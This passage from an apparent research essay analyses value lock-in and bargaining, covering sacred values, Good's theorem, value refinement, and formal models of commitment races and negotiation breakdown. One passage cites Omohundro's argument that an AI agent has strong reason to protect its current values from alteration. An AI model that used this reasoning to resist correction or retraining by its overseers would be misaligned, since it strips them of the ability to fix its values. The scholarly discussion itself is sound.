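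*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) describes how sacred values can rule out a deal. If two parties both regard control of the same place as sacred, they may find no division that both can accept. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, for example, is the holiest site in Judaism and also the location of the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam. The essay also cites Ginges and colleagues (2007) for the point that trying to bargain over a sacred value can backfire. So if a rival responds to firmness by improving its offer, as bargaining theory assumes, the better offer may make agreement less likely.

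Followers who hold sacred values can also punish leaders who compromise. In 1995 Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister, who had been willing to make concessions. The threat of such punishment binds a leader much as union members bind their officials in Schelling's example, but far more dangerously. This threat makes the leader's refusals more believable, but it also leaves fewer people willing to make a deal.

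Even values that seem absolute can give way. The essay suggests that imperial Japan regarded surrender as an unthinkable disgrace. It fought on after losing its navy and air force, and after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, but surrendered after the second bomb. A rival that learns from this may respond to a sacred value with more force.

These cases produced far more deadlock than concessions. But they come from the study of wars, so they leave out disputes in which one side saw that the other would not move and quietly gave way. They are better evidence that people will accept enormous losses for their values than that rivals always refuse to accommodate them.

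### Fanatics as bargainers

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is about people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and are willing to use any means. The essay argues that they want to lock in their values because they believe they already have the truth and have nothing to learn from further reflection. It also predicts that they will treat compromise as betrayal and rely on threats. Their threats are unusually believable, which gives these fanatics bargaining power. A hateful fanatic who threatens to start a world war is more convincing than the mild-mannered prime minister of a democracy who makes the same threat.

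North Korea offers some support for this. According to the essay, the regime has got away with abuses and belligerence despite an economy of only about $30 billion, partly because other countries believe it could and would do them enormous damage. Its weapons may explain as much of this as its ideology does, since a fanatical government without them could do little damage to other countries.

The same reputation makes a fanatic's promises hard to believe. The essay argues that war broke out between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because Finland could not trust the Soviet government to stop at the territory it demanded. The Soviet Union then relied on a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, which invaded it in 1941. The power with the 6,000-unit project avoids this problem because its rival knows that 6,000 units will satisfy it. The essay describes fanatics' desires as often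 insatiable. A rival that expects every concession to lead to another demand has less reason to make the first one, even if it is certain the fanatic will not back down.

The essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr. as someone who held radical views but remained open to evidence and sought allies across racial lines. It also cites Skitka and colleagues (2005), who found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and less cooperative, so fanaticism and conviction may be harder to separate in practice. Britain's decision in 1940 shows that a party can think through its options before refusing to bargain. Lord Halifax argued for talks with Hitler, and Churchill raised the possibility in the War Cabinet on May 27, the day before he told other members of the government that Britain would fight to the end.

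## What is lost when values are fixed before reflection?

A party that fixes its values early gives up the chance to reflect on them first. Decision theorists have a way to measure what that chance is worth, starting from a result about ordinary information.

### Why free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a choice. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had earlier proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

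Suppose a government must choose between two mines. The first will pay 100 if a certain ore is common and nothing if it is rare, and the two are equally likely. The second will pay 60 either way. The first mine is worth 50 on average, so the government picks the second and gets 60. If it can commission a free survey before choosing, it will open the first mine when the ore is common and get 100, and open the second when the ore is rare and get 60, for an average of 80. Even a survey that gave the wrong answer a fifth of the time would raise the average from 60 to 70.

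In general, if the evidence can turn out in several ways Eₖ and the options are Aⱼ, Good's theorem is that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ),

where EU is expected utility, the average value of an option weighted by probability. On the left, the chooser picks the best option for each result and then averages. On the right, the chooser has to pick one option for all the results. The two sides are equal only if the evidence could never change the choice. If the second mine paid 110 whatever happened, for example, the survey would be useless but harmless.

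The proof depends on assumptions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that observing something does not change it. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to make sure it is dry. Another is that the chooser expects to learn properly from the evidence. A prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to want more observations.

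Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds without outside evidence, for someone who is only going to think, as long as they regard the coming change in their beliefs as learning. Roughly, this means their present beliefs equal the average of the beliefs they might end up with. If they expected to become more confident of something, they should be more confident of it now.

### From information to values

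Good's theorem takes the chooser's options and values as given. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result for a chooser who is unsure of both.

London and Mohseni use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, in which actions, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. Any proposition, including an action, can be divided into more detailed ones. London and Mohseni call this refinement. A party starts with a rough description of an action, such as "spread our way of life," and then notices two ways of doing it.

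Suppose the power in the opening case rates its project at 60. On further thought, it might distinguish a version that includes farm animals from one that doesn't. It thinks it is equally likely to rate both versions at 60 or to rate one at 90 and the other at 30. If it launches the project without making the distinction, it is equally likely to end up with either version, so 60 is the right rating on average. If it thinks first, it can choose the better version, which it will rate at 60 half the time and 90 half the time, for an average of 75.

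The theorem rests on two conditions. The first, the refinement reflection principle, is that a party's present rating of an action equals the average rating it expects to give after refining it:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the ratings of the two versions, and q is the chance that carrying out the original plan would have meant carrying out the first version. The second condition is that the party thinks the two ratings might differ. The larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average of them, so E[max(u₁, u₂)] is greater than U₀(A). Refining the best available action therefore has a strictly positive expected value, whereas under Good's theorem the value of information can be zero.

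London and Mohseni also consider the case where each round of thinking involves some loss. If each round of refinement is expected to add less than the one before, the party should continue until the next round would add less than the loss, so the theorem is not an argument for reflecting forever. With expected gains of 15, 8, 4 and 2 and a loss of 3 per round, the party should stop after three rounds, with an expected net gain of 18.

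Refinement can also help a party whose values conflict. Someone committed to both honesty and compassion may have to choose between a cruel truth and a kind lie without knowing how much of one value is worth how much of the other. Thinking about different ways to tell the truth may turn up one that is both more honest and more compassionate than the lie, so they no longer need to weigh the two values against each other. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of finding such an option unless the person is already certain that none exists.

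However, the theorem covers only some of what people mean by reflection. London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences, and describe refinement as specifying more exactly the commitments a party already has. If citizens who always cared about suffering realize that their project will cause a great deal of it, that counts as refinement, but converting to a new religion does not.

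### The orange

London and Mohseni use a story about an arborist and a baker to illustrate the benefits of refinement for two parties. They find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first they think they can only divide it or fight over it and risk getting nothing. If they divide it, one can get more only by leaving less for the other.

Suppose an arborist and a baker both want the same orange. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavor pastries. If the whole orange is worth 100 to each of them, cutting it in half gives them 50 each, while giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker gives them 100 each.

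In most cases, though, both parties want some of everything. London and Mohseni model this by giving each party a weight for each part of the resource. The table shows what Nash's solution would give them, assuming that failure to agree is worth nothing and that half the seeds or half the rind is worth half as much as all of it.

| Arborist's weight on seeds | Baker's weight on seeds | Arborist gets | Baker gets |
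|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 60% | 67 | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The more two parties' weights differ, the more they can gain by trading. London and Mohseni prove that if the parties start from symmetric positions and think their weights might differ, both can expect to do better under Nash's solution after refinement than before it.

Their proof assumes that Nash's solution never gives a party less when more deals become possible. It sometimes does, which is one reason Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different solution. In the third row of the table, the arborist takes the whole gain and the baker ends up no better off than with half an orange. In this example, though, the two payoffs always add up to at least 100, so parties who don't yet know which position they will be in can still both expect to gain.

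The orange example shows a second way a party can lose by committing early. Suppose the arborist vows to accept no less than 60% of the fruit, by weight, before thinking about what it is for. The baker gives in and takes 40%. The arborist gets 60% of the seeds, worth 60, and is pleased to have beaten an even split by 10. But taking all the seeds and nothing else would have been worth 100 to the arborist. The vow rules out that trade because the seeds weigh far less than 60% of the orange. Compared with that trade, the arborist loses 40 and the baker loses 60, and neither may ever find out.

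The arborist wanted more orange trees all along but committed to a poor description of how to get them, so this loss can occur without any change in values. Two great powers could make the same mistake by dividing resources by total quantity if, for example, one cared mostly about places near Earth and the other about the total amount of matter it controlled. But waiting can also prevent deals, since some agreements are possible only while both sides are unsure what they will want.

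London and Mohseni find a similar effect even in zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. They start with a game in which each player has two moves, and let one player split a move into two variants. For each player, the variants are worth the same on average as the original move. But sometimes both players prefer the same variant. Suppose a country can patrol a disputed strait with crewed ships or drones, and both sides prefer drones because they make accidents less likely. The country will then drop the crewed patrols. Cases like this raise the players' expected combined payoff, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

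This does not work in chess or poker, where the rules keep the players' interests exactly opposed. The result also concerns only the sum of the two payoffs, in whichever equilibrium makes that sum largest, so it does not guarantee that the player who did the thinking gets a share of the gain.

### When it is better not to look

When a rival is watching, the theorem does not show that a party should always finish reflecting before it commits, even if reflection has a positive expected value. Economists have known since Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond.

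Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a simple case. Someone can take either a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already guessed whether they will look. If it predicted that they would look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If it predicted that they would not, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The person thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

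If they don't look, they will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they do look, they will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and will take the black box. By their present estimate, that box is worth only 50 cents. So it is better not to look, even though looking is free and the weather doesn't matter. (This reasoning uses causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it would bring about.)

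A power that begins a 50-year debate about its values tells its bargaining rival that it won't commit itself for 50 years, which invites the rival to commit first. In their results on games and bargaining, London and Mohseni compare the outcome with and without refinement, but they don't allow the rival to use that time to commit itself. They mention signals about a party's intention to reflect as a subject for future work.

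Schwarz describes another kind of exception, adapted from work by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. A reader who looks up the ending of a crime novel learns something true but no longer enjoys the book. A community might believe that its way of life is similar, and that members who examined their faith from the outside could never again live it wholeheartedly. Reflection would then destroy part of the way of life it was meant to evaluate.

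Vague values raise a further problem. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such agents should choose. A party starting to reflect may well be such an agent, unable to say whether it values one animal's life at a tenth of a human life or a thousandth, or even how likely each answer is. London and Mohseni's main theorem assumes that the party can at least put a number on its present options and on what it expects to find.

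Despite these exceptions, the basic argument still holds for a party that has no rival, has reasonably definite values and trusts its way of thinking. Such a party should reflect before fixing its values. A party with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do while it reflects.

### Whose standards count

In the opening case, the power's citizens decided after two generations that a quarter of their project was worthless. Locking in the project was a mistake by their standards, but it may have been a success by the standards of the people who wrote the constitution, because it stopped their grandchildren from dismantling something valuable.

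Steve Omohundro made the founders' case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper about how advanced AI systems could be expected to behave. He imagines an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would be content, but the original would regard the change as a disaster, so the original has a strong reason to protect its values. Nick Bostrom developed the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), but noted some exceptions. One is that an agent whose goals are visible to others may do better by changing them, for example because others will then trust it to keep its side of a deal. This reason for committing to values in bargaining applies even to an agent that would otherwise never let its values change.

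A party that wants to act on the values it would hold after careful thought will see a large loss in locking in its present values if those values are likely to change, while a party that treats its present values as final will see little. Bargaining theory cannot settle which attitude is right. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse makes a similar distinction between "humanity forever" views and views more open to change in values.

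The two attitudes differ less in practice than this suggests, because they conflict only over changes to final values, and most of what a party would lock in is not a final value. The arborist would regret the vow about 60% of the fruit even without ever questioning the goal of growing more trees. A founder who is certain that human happiness is all that matters can still be wrong about what makes people happy. Writing a plan into a constitution fixes many such judgments along with the values behind them, and even the book lover would want to correct the judgments that were wrong.

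Parties who want to be guided by their later, wiser selves may not have a single such self to follow. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. There are many ways to idealize someone, such as giving them more facts, more time, more experiences or a calmer temperament, and these can produce different values. Even the order in which a person hears the arguments may affect the result. Carlsmith doubts that any one of these processes is the authoritative one, and thinks that at some point a person simply has to choose.

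If that is right, there may be no single set of reflected values by which to judge a commitment. Depending on how its reflection went, a power might come to regard its project as nearly perfect or as half wasted. This weakens the case for waiting, since the power cannot treat reflection as a way to find an answer that already exists. But it does not strengthen the case for committing now. If several outcomes of reflection would be reasonable, a power that waits can still choose among them, whereas one that locks in its first thoughts has made that choice without knowing it had one.

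Some questions are especially hard to postpone because their answers determine what counts as a mistake. They include how to weigh evidence, when to trust an intuition over an argument, what makes a decision rational, and how to tell whether a change of mind is progress or the result of manipulation. Experience alone cannot settle these questions, since people need some answer to them before they can judge what experience shows.

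A commitment can fix the answers to questions of value by accident. Suppose a power writes into its constitution that later generations may revise the project in any way that a rational and well-informed citizen would approve. To make the clause enforceable, the drafters define "rational" by the best theory of their day. A century later, philosophers have abandoned that theory, but the courts must still apply it. The power left its values open to revision but locked in the method of revising them. Handing the problem to a more capable adviser, human or machine, does not remove the difficulty, because the adviser also starts with some view of what good reasoning is, and nobody can test that view the way they can test a bridge.

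### How much of the value survives

A single quantity, the retained value v, makes it easier to compare the loss from lock-in with the leverage it may bring. It is the worth of a share used under the party's unreflected values, as a fraction of its worth if used under reflected values, with both judged by the reflected values. In the opening case v was 0.75, because the citizens came to value their 6,000 units at 4,500. If reflection would have changed nothing, v is 1. A party that regards its present values as final will set v at or near 1 by definition.

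*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define a fraction of value, and the same method can define v. After reflecting, the party would compare having the locked-in use of its share for certain with a gamble in which it either gets to use the share as it now thinks best or loses it altogether. If it is indifferent between the two when the chance of winning the gamble is 75%, then v is 0.75.

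Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future for humanity "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, mainly because a single flaw can lose most of the value. If the value of a future is the product of five factors, a society that scored 80% on each would achieve only 33% of the possible value. One that scored perfectly on four and 10% on the fifth would achieve 10%, although its average score would be 82%.

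Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, provides one such factor. Suppose a party's share could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each, or 1,000 billion people with a well-being of 10 each. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its well-being minus a threshold, here 20, so a life below the threshold subtracts value. The table gives the results in billions of units.

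| | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1,000 billion people at 10 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

If the party locks in the smaller population but would have come to accept the total view, v is 0.1. If it locks in the larger one but would have come to accept the critical-level view, v is below zero, so the party would have done better to leave its share unused. Both choices are therefore risky in this example, even though either society might look attractive to the people living in it.

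History gives some reason to take such errors seriously. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, and often even the victims did not see that they were wrong. A state that permanently fixed its values in 1700 would probably have kept several of these practices. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the present world is deeply flawed according to many of today's moral outlooks, including religious conservatism, environmentalism and socialism, though for different reasons.

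That last point is weaker evidence about v than about the future in general. It shows how much a socialist would lose if a religious conservative controlled the resources. But v compares a party's values with those the same party would reach by reflection, and these may be much closer together, since a socialist may still hold socialist values after reflecting.

One objection to the argument itself comes from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism," the view that a future is mostly great if people are free, prosperous and able to live as they wish. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural environment. On the easygoing view, a party could lock in much of this early and lose little. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that plausible moral views of this kind are surprisingly hard to construct.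 If value increases with scale, for example, a galaxy full of flourishing societies could be billions of times better than a civilization confined to the solar system.

They concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were certain. Anyone who would still reject that gamble after careful thought must think those futures achieve more than 60% of the possible value. Some people's values may not allow such comparisons, in which case v has no definite size.

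Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale measures against the best feasible future, whereas v measures against what the party would achieve after reflecting, so a low score on their scale does not imply an equally low v, either. If the party would achieve 20% of the best feasible value with its unreflected values and 40% with its reflected ones, v is 0.5. If reflection would not improve on the 20%, v is 1. A low v therefore requires that reflection would help a lot. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to think it could. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People can likewise reach a narrow target if they aim for it and can keep correcting their mistakes, but lock-in prevents that correction.

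A small v also shouldn't suggest a bleak outcome. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future as barren or hollow because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Today's world with all its pain removed might be such a future. The people in it could have excellent lives, and the whole loss would be better things that never happened.

None of this measures v, so any figure for it is an assumption about how far a party's values would move and how much the movement would matter. For example, a party might guess that there is a 70% chance that its values would survive reflection unchanged, a 20% chance that half of their worth would turn out to be illusory, and a 10% chance that nearly all of it would. Its expected v would then be about 0.8. Someone who gives more weight to the table on population ethics could defend 0.3, and a committed traditionalist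 could defend 0.99.

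## How often do rival commitments end in breakdown?

A party that fixes its values early may lose some of their worth even if its rival gives way. If the rival has committed too, both may lose everything they could have gained from a deal. Economists have studied how often two rational bargainers would let this happen, and their answers range from never to almost always, depending on how reliable commitments are and why they fail.

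### Why rational bargainers collide

Two parties who can foresee that their talks will break down have a reason to ask for less. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, showed that talks may still break down if each party makes its demand before knowing how hard it will be to back down. For example, a government might promise its citizens 60% of a resource without knowing how angry they would be if it settled for 50%.

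In Crawford's model, both parties name their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what backing down would cost it, then decides whether to do so. If both stick to their demands, both get nothing. The analysis concentrates on the case in which backing down costs either nothing or more than any deal is worth. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates this case more simply. If both parties back down, each gets what the other offered, plus half of anything left over.

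Suppose the parties are dividing 100 units, and each has a 20% chance of being unable to back down. If both demand 50, each gets 50. The table shows what happens if one of them demands 60 instead.

| Who is unable to back down | Chance | Party demanding 60 gets | Party demanding 50 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 55 | 45 |
| Only the party demanding 60 | 16% | 60 | 40 |
| Only the party demanding 50 | 16% | 50 | 50 |
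| Both | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 52.8 | 43.2 |

On average, the party with the higher demand gains 2.8 units and its rival loses 6.8. The rival can reason the same way, and in one equilibrium both demand 60. Each then expects 48 units, because 4% of the time neither can back down and both get nothing. Both would prefer the even split, but neither can do better by changing only its own demand. A party that demanded 50 instead would average about 43, and one that demanded 40 would get exactly 40. If a party demanded more than 60, its rival would hold firm even when free to back down, and that party would average 32.

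Dutta proves that if each party's chance of being unable to back down is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. More reliable commitments make an even split stable, which removes the risk. If the chance is 90%, a party that raises its demand from 50 to 60 will probably meet a rival that cannot yield, and it would get only about 10 on average. But reliable commitments can also make breakdown far more likely. At the same 90%, there is another equilibrium in which each party expects the other to be aggressive and both demand 95, and it ends in breakdown 81% of the time.

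### When both sides demand everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, each party either stays flexible or pays a small cost to attempt a binding commitment. Ellingsen and Miettinen look for outcomes that survive iterated strict dominance, which means repeatedly crossing out any option that does worse than some alternative against every option the rival has left.

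Suppose two flexible parties would split 100 units evenly, and a commitment costs 1 unit. Committing to 50 or less wastes that unit, since a flexible party would do at least as well without paying it. Each party therefore knows that its rival will either stay flexible or demand more than half. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) explains why, instead of demanding 60, a party can do better by committing to all 100 units with a 60% chance and otherwise staying flexible. If the rival is flexible, this averages 80 units instead of 60. If the rival has demanded more than half, a demand for 60 gets nothing, while the random choice sometimes leaves the party free to accept what remains. The party also pays for a commitment less often. The same reasoning rules out every demand below 100.

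Each party is left with two options, to stay flexible or to demand everything. If commitments never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two of them, one party takes the whole surplus and the other stays flexible. In the third, both parties choose between the two options at random. With the numbers above, each would then demand everything 98% of the time, so bargaining would break down about 96% of the time and each party could expect only 1 unit.

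If commitments sometimes fail, the only stable outcome is for both parties to demand everything. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, each commitment has a 50% chance of holding, and one party commits to demanding everything. If the other stays flexible, it gets 50 units when its rival's commitment fails, for an average of 25. If it also demands everything, it has a 25% chance of getting all 100 units, when only its own commitment holds, and a 25% chance of getting 50, when both fail. That averages 37.5 units, or 36.5 after subtracting the 1 unit used to commit. Demanding everything is also better against a flexible rival, so each party does it whatever it expects the other to do.

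Breakdown occurs when both commitments hold. If each holds with probability q, the chance of breakdown is q², which is 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. The table compares this outcome with the Crawford equilibrium described above. The expected shares leave out the small cost of committing.

| Chance that each commitment holds | Demand if revoking costs are private | Demand if commitments hold by luck | Chance of breakdown | Each party's expected share |
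|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 100 | 4% | 48 |
| 50% | 75 | 100 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 95 | 100 | 81% | 9.5 |

The risk is the same in both models, but the parties in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model have no safer equilibrium to choose. Better methods of commitment also leave both parties worse off. If the two great powers in the opening case each had a 90% chance of making their clauses permanent, they would end up with the gamble about four times out of five.

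Players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment were much less aggressive when both could commit. But their commitments always held, so they were never tempted to be aggressive in the hope that a rival's commitment would fail.

### When a larger demand is harder to enforce

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment holds or fails by chance, whatever the parties have demanded. Dutta argues that this assumption produces much of the conflict. In a preliminary version of Dutta's paper, Dutta accepts that a huge penalty could force a party to stick to its demand, but questions why anything would force it to back down regardless of what its rival does. A party that can back down with little penalty will still hold firm if it expects its rival to yield.

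In Dutta's alternative, the parties always choose whether to back down. They make their demands under uncertainty, but before choosing they learn, with slight errors, how much each would lose by backing down. Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. At first nobody could tell which side the public would support. Huge rallies then made it plain that Hazare would lose credibility with a large following if he compromised and that the government had less to lose, so the government backed down.

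Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and face the same cost of revoking a commitment. One demands 70 units and the other demands 60. By yielding, the party that demanded 70 would get 40 minus the cost, and the other would get 30 minus the cost. If the cost is 35, only the party that demanded 70 gains by yielding, so it yields. If the cost is below 30, either party might yield, but their slight uncertainty about the cost leads both to expect the larger demand to fail, because the party that made it gains more by yielding. If the cost is above 40, neither yields.

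The party with the larger demand therefore never wins, and each party would prefer to have made the smaller one. Each has a reason to undercut the other until their demands are compatible. Dutta proves that bargaining between parties who face the same revoking cost never breaks down in equilibrium, however likely high costs are. If their costs are independent, they still avoid breakdown as long as high costs are at least about as common as they would be if every level of cost were equally likely. In Dutta's later model, where both sides know the costs from the start, parties can also agree at once.

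This reassurance depends on the penalty for backing down varying by degree. When the penalty is either zero or prohibitive, Dutta finds that breakdown can happen even if both sides know the penalties and always face the same one. A politician who breaks a promise may lose a few votes or many, so the reassuring version applies. A power that tries to write its values permanently into its constitution is closer to the all-or-nothing version, because its successors either can amend the clause or cannot. Ellingsen and Miettinen's higher estimates are harder to dismiss for commitments of that kind.

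Rival commitments can also hurt both sides when they do reach a deal. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) studies leaders who announce demands to their citizens and lose public support if they accept less. If both would lose similar amounts of support, each has a reason to make a high public demand, and both end up worse off. Suppose two leaders would split 100 units evenly without announcements. If only one publicly demands 60, that leader gets it. If both do, they still settle for 50 each, but each loses the equivalent of 5 units in public support. The table lists leader A's payoff first.

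| | Leader B stays quiet | Leader B demands 60 in public |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A stays quiet | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Leader A demands 60 in public | 60, 40 | 45, 45 |

Unlike a driver in Chicken, each leader does better by making the demand, whatever the other does. Both therefore make it and get 45 each, when they could have had 50. Counting only failed negotiations would miss this loss.

### Repeated bargaining

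Parties who expect to bargain again may have more reason to be moderate. In Pei's model, two parties divide a new surplus in every period, and each can stay flexible or pay a cost to commit to getting at least half. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached, so each division becomes the default for the next. Pei finds that when the cost of committing is small, there are equilibria in which patient parties commit to exactly half in almost every period. If outside events determined the default instead, Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument would apply in every period, and any party that committed would demand the whole surplus.

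Rival commitments can end in breakdown because a concession sets a precedent. Suppose the default is an even split and one party suddenly demands everything. If its rival has stayed flexible, the rival gets nothing now and its default share for the next period is also nothing. If the rival has committed to half, the demands are incompatible and both get nothing this period, but the default remains an even split. Committing to half therefore protects a party's future share. Both parties must still demand everything occasionally, because otherwise this protection wouldn't be worth what each gives up for it.

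Pei's model also has equilibria in which the parties often clash, so the result does not guarantee moderation. The result also depends on a long series of divisions. Two powers that divide a resource once, permanently, have no future bargains to protect, and they may lose the whole surplus in a single clash.

The risk of breakdown also depends on how long commitments last. According to Miettinen and Perea, the parties in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model may be unable to avoid conflict because their commitments are irreversible, easy to make and uncertain, and because they can attempt them only before negotiations begin. In Miettinen and Perea's own model, commitments last one round and the parties agree immediately. Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014) studies commitments that last for many rounds but can fail at any time. In the one equilibrium they find, the parties fight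 a war of attrition. Permanently fixed values are closer to these lasting commitments.

### More than two parties

Adding parties makes agreement harder if each has a veto. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study groups of three or more that divide a surplus over as many rounds as they need. At the start of each round, every party can announce the smallest share it will accept, and each announcement has the same chance of becoming binding. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the parties lose some value through delay and start again.

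When everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands so much that a deal is possible only if at most one commitment holds. There may also be an equilibrium in which everyone asks for an equal share, but it exists only if commitments are reliable enough. With n parties, the chance that a commitment holds must be at least

((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

A party that demands more than an equal share gains only if someone else's commitment fails. Suppose three parties have each committed to a third of 100 units, and waiting another round would reduce the value of a deal by 10%. A party whose commitment fails will accept 30, which leaves an extra 3.3 units for whoever makes the proposal. Another party can try to capture them by raising its own demand to 36.7. Assume that party's own commitment holds. If commitments hold half the time, it gains the extra units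 50% of the time and loses the same amount 25% of the time, so it does better on average with the higher demand. If they hold 70% of the time, it gains 34% of the time and loses 49% of the time, so it does better with an equal share.

The table shows the chance that a round fails when everyone is as aggressive as possible and how reliable commitments must be for equal shares to be an equilibrium. The two-party figures come from the same formulas.

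| Parties | Round fails if commitments hold 50% of the time | Round fails if commitments hold 90% of the time | Reliability needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 97% | 63% |
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 10 | 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

A failed round loses less value than a permanent breakdown. With three parties and the same 10% loss from delay, aggressive demands waste about 9% of the total value if commitments hold half the time, and about 78% if they hold 90% of the time. Meeting more often does not necessarily help. When rounds follow each other almost immediately, equal shares become an equilibrium for any number of parties, but the aggressive equilibrium remains and leaves each party with almost nothing.

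Requiring the consent of all but one party, rather than every party, removes the problem because the proposer can leave out the party with the highest demand. The parties then compete to be included, and none of them commits to more than it would get by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that such a rule could help the European Union, which requires unanimity for certain decisions. They also mention the Turkish president's public stance on Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from other members.

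Removing the need for unanimous consent works only if the other parties can go ahead without the one they leave out. A member state that loses a vote usually accepts the result, but a great power excluded from a division of resources may be able to stop it by force, and would then still have a veto in practice. The remedy cannot work between two parties, because a deal that needs only one party's consent is not an agreement.

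### When both sides want only a fair share

Parties can make incompatible commitments without being greedy. In the earlier example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems with different ideas of bullying had conflicting standards of fairness. There is a reasonable argument for each standard, so the systems could clash without either making a careless mistake.

In the earlier case, two parties divide 100 units. Party 1 can use all of them, and party 2 can use at most 50. Each party's payoff is a fraction of the best it could get, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If party 1's payoff is x, the most party 2 can get is 1 when x is at most 0.5, and 2(1 − x) when x is higher. Nash's solution gives party 1 a payoff of 0.5 and party 2 a payoff of 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the two payoffs equal, so x = 2(1 − x) and both get 2/3.

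If each party insists on the solution that favors it, no agreement satisfies both. Party 1 then gives up 1/2 to hold out for an extra 1/6, and party 2 gives up 2/3 to hold out for an extra 1/3.

Party 1 can defend its standard by comparing the example with a case where the possibilities are worse. If the most party 2 could get were 1 − x, both solutions would give each party 0.5. Moving from that case to the example doubles party 2's payoff under Nash's solution but gives party 1 nothing extra. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both parties gain.

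Party 2 can reply that party 1's claim depends on deals that neither of them is proposing. Suppose they rule out every deal that would give party 1 more than 2/3. Nash's solution stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives party 1 only about 0.57, because party 1's best possible payoff has fallen. It seems odd that removing deals neither party was proposing should change what is fair. Theorists have known about both objections for decades and still use both solutions, so two careful parties could easily favor different ones.

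*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains when such clashes are possible. If two parties are in mirror-image positions, every impartial standard recommends treating them alike, for example by tossing a fair coin. Impartial standards conflict only when the parties' positions differ, which is likely when they commit to different values. In the example above, the clash arises because only party 1 can use more than half of the resources.

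Commitments can still end in breakdown when the parties share a standard of fairness, because they may disagree about the facts. Suppose both accept Nash's solution for dividing 100 units of equal value. Party 1 thinks that without a deal it would get 40 and its rival 10, so it considers 65 its fair share. Party 2 thinks they would get 25 each, so it considers 50 its fair share. Their demands add up to 115. Stastny and colleagues say their own methods do not address the problem of conflicting beliefs like these.

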